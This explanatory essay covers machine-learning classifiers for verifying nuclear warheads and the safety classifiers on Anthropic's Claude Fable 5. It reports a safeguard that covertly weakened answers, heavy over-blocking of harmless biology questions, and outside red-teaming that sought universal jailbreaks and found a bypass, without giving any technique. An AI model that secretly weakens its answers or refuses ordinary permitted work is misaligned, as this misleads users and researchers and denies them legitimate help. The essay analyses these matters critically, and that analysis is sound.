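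A toy version of RSA, an older encryption method, shows how a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers. To encrypt a number, cube it, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. This turns 2 into 8 and 3 into 27. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 216, which leaves a remainder of 18, and 18 is also the encryption of 6. The computer has multiplied 2 by 3 without seeing either number or the answer. Newer methods also allow addition, so a computer can run a whole neural network this way. But every step adds random noise to the encrypted numbers, and removing it takes a lot of computation.

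In the warhead classification system, a neutral authority runs the network. Two identical branches each reduce one measurement to a short list of features, and a final layer calculates how similar the two lists are. Because the encryption software could handle only small numbers, the researchers limited the test to one point of the image and one of eight detectors. Running the test set still took about 350 hours on a single processor thread.

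The test set had 34 simulated comparisons, all based on one warhead model. Over 16 repetitions, the encrypted network was right 93.4% of the time. It never accepted a fake, but it rejected 22.5% of the genuine objects. Given these figures, only about 24 of the comparisons can have involved fakes. Even if those were a random sample, the network could accept up to one fake in eight.

Encryption hides the measurements from the authority, but it doesn't show that they came from the object in the container. The design also doesn't specify who would hold the decryption key, and whoever holds it can read all the measurements.

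### The Chinese neutron scheme

In May 2025, newspapers reported that China had developed an AI weapons inspector. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) described millions of simulated components and "extremely high accuracy". The original paper, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), gives no figure for the number of components or the accuracy. It describes a simulation, and nobody has yet reported building the device.

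In the simulation, a neutron source makes uranium-235 in the object split and release more neutrons. These pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes. The host has filled 60% of the holes with plastic rods in a secret pattern. The wall scrambles the picture before the neutrons reach an array of non-electronic detectors. A neural network then uses the scrambled counts to classify whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction, without needing a golden copy.

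In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, fakes gave visibly lower neutron counts when the enrichment was cut from 96% to 49%, or when 4 of the 12 kilograms of uranium were missing. Loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as the warhead count as genuine. The researchers present this as evidence that the network doesn't depend on the secret design, but it also means that a host with spare uranium could hand over that uranium and keep the warhead.

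The scheme borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which a cheater with a 50% chance of surviving each round has a 1 in 65,536 chance of surviving 16. That calculation assumes the rounds are independent, but a fake that fools the network through one wall may well fool it through the next, because the uranium inside hasn't changed. Repetition could also harm the host, because if the inspector sees the counts from many random walls, their average should look more and more like the unscrambled picture.

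The four designs had different test sets, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable:

| Design | What it stores | Golden copy | Accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 4 scores | No | 83% | 5,136 simulated spectra |
| Buffered classifier | Up to 1,024 numbers | No | 86% | 8,096 simulated spectra |
| Encrypted comparison | Encrypted measurements | Yes | 93% | 34 simulated comparisons |
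| Neutron scheme | Scrambled neutron counts | No | Not given | Simulations of unstated number |

### How both sides can check the device

Specialists say that the inspector "authenticates" the device by checking that its measurements are genuine, and that the host "certifies" it by checking that it doesn't leak secrets. Neither Sandia paper from 2023 tries to solve the problem of how to do these checks.

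The software is the easier part to verify. Both countries could generate the training data and train the classifier together, as Lyu and colleagues propose, and then seal the finished program. This would make it harder for either side to plant a hidden trigger, such as a trace of an isotope that always turns the light green. Simpler classifiers are also easier to check. The linear one has about 32,500 weights, while the first layer of the largest buffered classifier has over 8 million.

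Computer chips are harder to check, because they can contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s. Kowitt and colleagues went further and built an information barrier without any digital chips or software. People can X-ray, test or take apart each of its roughly 500 ordinary electronic components, only 15 of which carry the raw signal from the detector. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a component, and that they haven't dealt with the detector, power supply or cables.

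Random selection can help with both hardware and software. The inspector supplies n copies of the device, and the host picks n − 2 of them to take apart. Both sides then use the remaining two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that a rigged device escapes detection at

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies, the formula gives a 1 in 45 chance that two particular copies both survive. But if the inspector rigs only one of the ten, it has a 2 in 10 chance of surviving, and one rigged device may be enough to leak a secret. The inspector would have to supply 90 copies to reduce that risk to 1 in 45.

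### Whether this is accurate enough for a treaty

If a host presented 100 genuine warheads and the buffered classifier made mistakes equally often in both classes, it would reject about 14 of them. The inspector therefore couldn't treat a rejection as evidence of cheating, and the host couldn't show that it was a mistake without revealing more about the weapon.

The classifier looks better at catching fakes. If the host presented two fakes chosen at random, both would pass only about 2% of the time. But a cheating host would look for a fake that passes, and could test candidates privately on a copy of the classifier. The 86% figure doesn't measure how hard it would be to find one.

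Measuring the same object again wouldn't help much either. The simulated spectra contained no noise, so the mistakes came from the objects themselves, and a second measurement would repeat them.

A classifier for a real treaty could be more accurate than the Sandia classifiers, because it would cover only a few types of warhead instead of an enormous range of objects. The Sandia project's final summary, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues' *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification through machine learning*, already reports over 90% accuracy, though it doesn't describe the test. But weapons-grade material isn't necessarily a warhead, so an inspector would need other evidence even if the classifier made no mistakes, such as an unbroken record of where the object has been since it left its missile. Komkov and colleagues intend their classifier as one part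 of a larger system.

If inspectors have a golden copy they trust, they may not need machine learning at all. Kowitt and colleagues sent neutrons through real uranium plates and counted how many arrived in two time windows, one of which is sensitive to uranium-235. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. A foil of secret thickness in the beam kept the ratio from revealing how much uranium was in the plate. They tested only flat plates and have not yet tried a fake that has the right material in the wrong shape. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) also demonstrates a neutron imaging system that correctly confirms matching objects and rejects others.

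## Telling users about the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5

A company that uses classifiers to stop people from misusing a language model has to decide how much to tell its users about them, knowing that anything it says also reaches the few it wants to stop. The choice is easier for two countries that want to inspect warheads, because they can build a classifier together and both read its weights.

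The AI company Anthropic faced this choice when it released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners could use. The two models differ in their safeguards, particularly their classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for help with a restricted task, or when the model produces something harmful.

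When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, which could still answer ordinary questions, such as how photosynthesis works, but would be less useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

### How written rules become a classifier

Nobody can write a formula that separates dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. Anthropic instead writes rules in plain language, which it calls the classifier's constitution, and turns them into training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method:

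1. People write rules for permitted and restricted content. For example, they might permit questions about how vaccines work and restrict help with making a virus more contagious.
2. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each rule. The rule supplies the label, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.
3. A training procedure fits the classifier to the examples.

Without the rules about permitted content, a classifier could learn that any mention of a virus is dangerous, much as Google's toxicity classifier learned to treat the word "black" as a sign of abuse. To prevent this, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier with public weights, was trained on generated harmless examples that share their topic and vocabulary with harmful ones. A historian's question about gas attacks in the First World War would be an example.

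People can read the rules and easily change them, but the trained classifier's decisions may differ from the rules, and only tests can show how closely they match.

The cybersecurity safeguard has two stages, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A probe checks Fable's activations for signs of misuse, and a second classifier classifies the requests the probe flags. The second classifier can be slower and more thorough because it processes only a small share of the traffic. If the probe flagged 2% of harmless requests and the second classifier confirmed a quarter of those, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.5%.

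### Why most alarms are false

When harmful requests are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is only 0.5%. If 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and the classifier catches all 10, it also flags 0.5% of the other 999,990, which is about 5,000 harmless requests. Only about one flag in 500 is correct.

In general, if a share h of requests is harmful, the classifier catches a share s of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then

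share of flags that are correct = h × s / (h × s + (1 − h) × f)

The base rate, h, is the share of cases that are harmful. Half of the flags here would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to about 1 in 100,000.

A flag is therefore very weak evidence against the person who sent the request. It can still justify a mild response such as a fallback. It may be worth giving 5,000 people a somewhat weaker answer to deny 10 attackers Fable's help, but it would not be worth closing all 5,010 accounts.

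Anthropic accepts extra false alarms on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning that they also block requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary is still far from anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Base rates also matter when people review conversations afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations. Each assessment therefore includes a priority score to show reviewers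 where to start, and the system caught 94% of the high-priority cases. The 78% and 94% figures are measured against another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both systems missed.

### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers triggers a fallback.

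The system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety disclosures, described another safeguard. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as designing chips for AI or building systems that spread training across many computers. Willison (2026) quotes the original paragraph, in which Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user."

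Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three ways to limit its answers: changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers began protesting within hours. Some objected to the restriction, others to the secrecy, and many to both.

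Anthropic defends the restriction in its *System Card* (2026), saying it worries about speeding up other developers whose models may be just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, but they wouldn't stop the people most willing to break them. Anthropic also told Fortune that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

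Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that it would hinder people who develop AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. Anthropic maintained that the classifiers target a narrow set of tasks and do not affect most AI research, but outsiders could not confirm this.

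Anthropic kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one. They learn from each notice whether a request triggered the safeguard, so it needs a wide margin, which takes time to build and causes more false alarms. Anthropic could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts both the restriction and this reasoning about probing, but still considers the secrecy unacceptable. If a safeguard is invisible, everyone who works on machine learning has to wonder whether a poor answer is an honest one, so the damage reaches far beyond 0.03% of requests. thezvi would prefer visible fallbacks even if they happened ten times as often, which would be 3,000 requests in a million. This seems right to me, partly because hidden weakening also corrupts research. Someone who tested Fable on chip design would have measured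 the safeguard and reported the result as the model's ability.

Anthropic gave in on 10 June, the day after the launch. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and announced that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It revised the system card the next day.

People who use Claude's apps now see which model answered. Developers who call the model directly get a refusal with a category, such as biology, and can choose to have another model answer automatically. Anthropic warned that the visible safeguard would produce more false alarms, but didn't estimate how many. The change also doesn't address Howard's objection, since rivals still can't use Fable for this work.

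### From the redeployment to Fable 5.2

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers found a way around one of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, it suspended the models for everyone. Amazon's report described software flaws that Fable had found, and Anthropic says less capable models could find the same ones.

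Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms in routine programming, and Anthropic again gave no figure. Users complained that the model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, within a day, an outside testing group showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

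The biology classifier caused the most ridicule. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated test without a named author, gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard exam collection:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
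| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The sample is small, and the tester took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of choosing at random. But blocks on all 15 questions in a subject are very unlikely to be chance. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

Anthropic had announced at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both results can be true, because if 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%. The average was reassuring for most users, but a biology teacher could not use it to estimate how often fallbacks would occur in their own sessions.

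In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now pass the classifier far more often, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still lead to a fallback. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task.

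Even after an 85% cut, most of the remaining flags could be wrong. In the example with 5,010 flags, about 750 would remain. Even if these included all 10 harmful requests, harmless ones would outnumber them by about 74 to 1. The figure also doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful research and on dual-use research, which can serve good or bad ends.

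Fable 5.1 followed in September. It has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so the difference between their scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. paddo points to a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 74.6% on a related science test, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. These are different tests, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the safeguards have improved.

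Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules. Conversations with Fable 5.2 still switch to another model for requests involving offensive cybersecurity, much of dual-use biology and a narrow set of AI development tasks. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the others. If someone tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning, no model answers. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

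To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything. It does this for biology, distillation and AI development, where it says false-positive rates are lowest. It doesn't state the rates, so customers charged for a wrongly blocked request can't tell how rare such errors are.

### Which figures outsiders could check

| Figure | Could outsiders check it? |
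|---|---|
| Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No, this requires Anthropic's traffic |
| Hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic | No, and even the affected users couldn't tell |
| 43 of 120 exam questions blocked | Yes, for as long as the same classifier was running |
| Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases | Only people who knew the technique |
| Biology fallbacks down by about 85% | Partly, by repeating a fixed set of questions before and after |
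| Gap of 5.1 points between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Only people with access to both models |
| Self-assessment finds 78% at a 1% false-positive rate | No, this requires private conversations |

For the most part, outsiders could check only what happened to their own requests, and they could do so only because the fallbacks were visible. Visible fallbacks also let them notice some silent updates like those that troubled users of Perspective.

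### When people adapt to the rule

Anthropic's argument for secrecy falls under strategic classification, the study of how people change their inputs to get the label they want. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues described this behavior as a game in 2016. The provider publishes a rule, and each person then changes their input if the better label is worth the effort or expense. The provider tries to choose the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has adapted.

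Suppose that the invented lender's applicants repay their loans if they have at least 500 points, and otherwise don't. Every applicant can gain up to 50 points through changes that have no effect on repayment, and thinks a loan is worth that effort. If the lender publishes a threshold of 500, everyone who starts with at least 450 gets a loan, including many who won't repay. If it publishes 550, only those who start with at least 500 can reach it, so the lender makes no mistakes. But good customers who start with 500 to 549 points have to make changes to get a loan, and the lender rejects any who don't.

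Anthropic's safety margin is a similar shift. It is meant to account for people who push against the boundary, but it also causes false alarms for harmless users who don't adapt their requests.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ganesh Ghalme, Vineet Nair and colleagues, shows that keeping the rule secret to avoid this problem can increase the classifier's errors. People who don't know the rule have to guess it, for example from their friends' results. Suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 550 secret, and 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants have between 500 and 549 points. If half of these guess that 549 is enough and stop there, the lender turns away 500 good customers, and its error rate rises from 0 to 5%. Ghalme and colleagues call this increase the price of opacity.

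Secrecy doesn't always hurt the lender. If the secret threshold were 500, a high-risk applicant with 470 points might guess that it was 490, raise their score only that far, and be rejected, which would help the lender. The paper gives conditions under which secrecy does harm, and whether they hold depends on how well people guess and how many of them are near the threshold.

Neither paper settles what Anthropic should do. In the basic models, a lost customer and a bad loan are equally serious, whereas a single successful bioweapon would be far worse than thousands of blocked homework questions. Attackers can also try many more times than a loan applicant can. But people in both papers learn their result, so a rejected applicant can try another bank. Fable's users in June didn't know they had a reason to try another model.

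### From existence to weights

Revealing that a classifier exists does a provider little harm, since serious attackers will expect one. Disclosure lets chip designers choose another model and lets researchers account for the classifier in their results. Anthropic disclosed that its hidden safeguard existed, but in a document that few customers would read to the end.

A notice that the classifier has fired is more useful to both users and attackers. Users can appeal, rephrase an unclear question or avoid relying on a weaker answer, while attackers learn a little about what triggers the classifier. Providers can limit what attackers learn by naming only a category. A vaccine researcher who sees "biology" knows which access programme to apply to, but the label doesn't reveal which part of the request caused the block. Anthropic also keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, partly to find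 attacks spread over many requests. This helps it keep showing notices, but gives its customers less privacy.

Whether to publish the full constitution is a harder question. Publishing it would let biologists argue about where the line should be and let outsiders test whether the classifier follows its rules. SCHUFA gained both benefits when it published its scoring formula. But a borrower can't easily make a bank account older, whereas anyone can reword a request, and a detailed list of restricted topics could point people towards dangerous work. Anthropic publishes the broad topics and keeps the detailed rules private. It could probably publish more of the rules about permitted content, which would help harmless users most.

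I see no good safety reason for Anthropic to withhold the false-positive rate for each subject, though the argument is different for false-negative rates. A biology teacher could use the false-positive rate to decide whether Fable is worth paying for, and it would be little help to an attacker. Anthropic can estimate it by having people read a random sample of flagged requests.

Publishing miss rates could show attackers which subjects have the weakest protection, and the rates are also very hard to measure. As with the bank's 30 fraudulent payments, catching 30 out of 30 harmful requests would show only that the miss rate is below about 10%. If 10 in a million requests are harmful, people would have to read about 3 million random requests to find 30. Companies therefore use attacks written by testers, and the measured rate depends on how good those attacks are.

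Publishing the classifiers' weights, as *HaloGuard 1.0* did, would help researchers but also let attackers practise in private, as with Perspective. That is a strong reason for a company guarding against biological weapons to keep the weights secret. The weights would also be less useful to researchers in Fable's case, because the cybersecurity probe reads the activations of a model that outsiders don't have.

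### Testing by outside bodies

A provider can also show the details to outside testers in confidence, though they might leak. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. After the June suspension, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

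These tests are better evidence than a company's own assurance, but Anthropic chose which results to announce and how to describe them. A failed search is also weak evidence that attackers with more time or skill would fail.

There is also no agreed way to judge what testers find. Amazon's discovery led to a suspension of more than two weeks, although Anthropic considered the discovery minor. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such discoveries on how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. A common scale would help, but the companies drafting it would benefit from low severity scores.

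The tests Anthropic has described looked mainly for harmful requests that get through. An outside body could also measure false alarms by reading 1,000 randomly chosen flagged requests, enough to estimate the share that are harmless to within about 3 percentage points. To protect privacy, the reviewers could work on Anthropic's computers and publish only totals, as Amsterdam did with its welfare data. They would also need proof that their sample was drawn at random from all the flags, which Anthropic could provide by committing to the full list before they draw from it.
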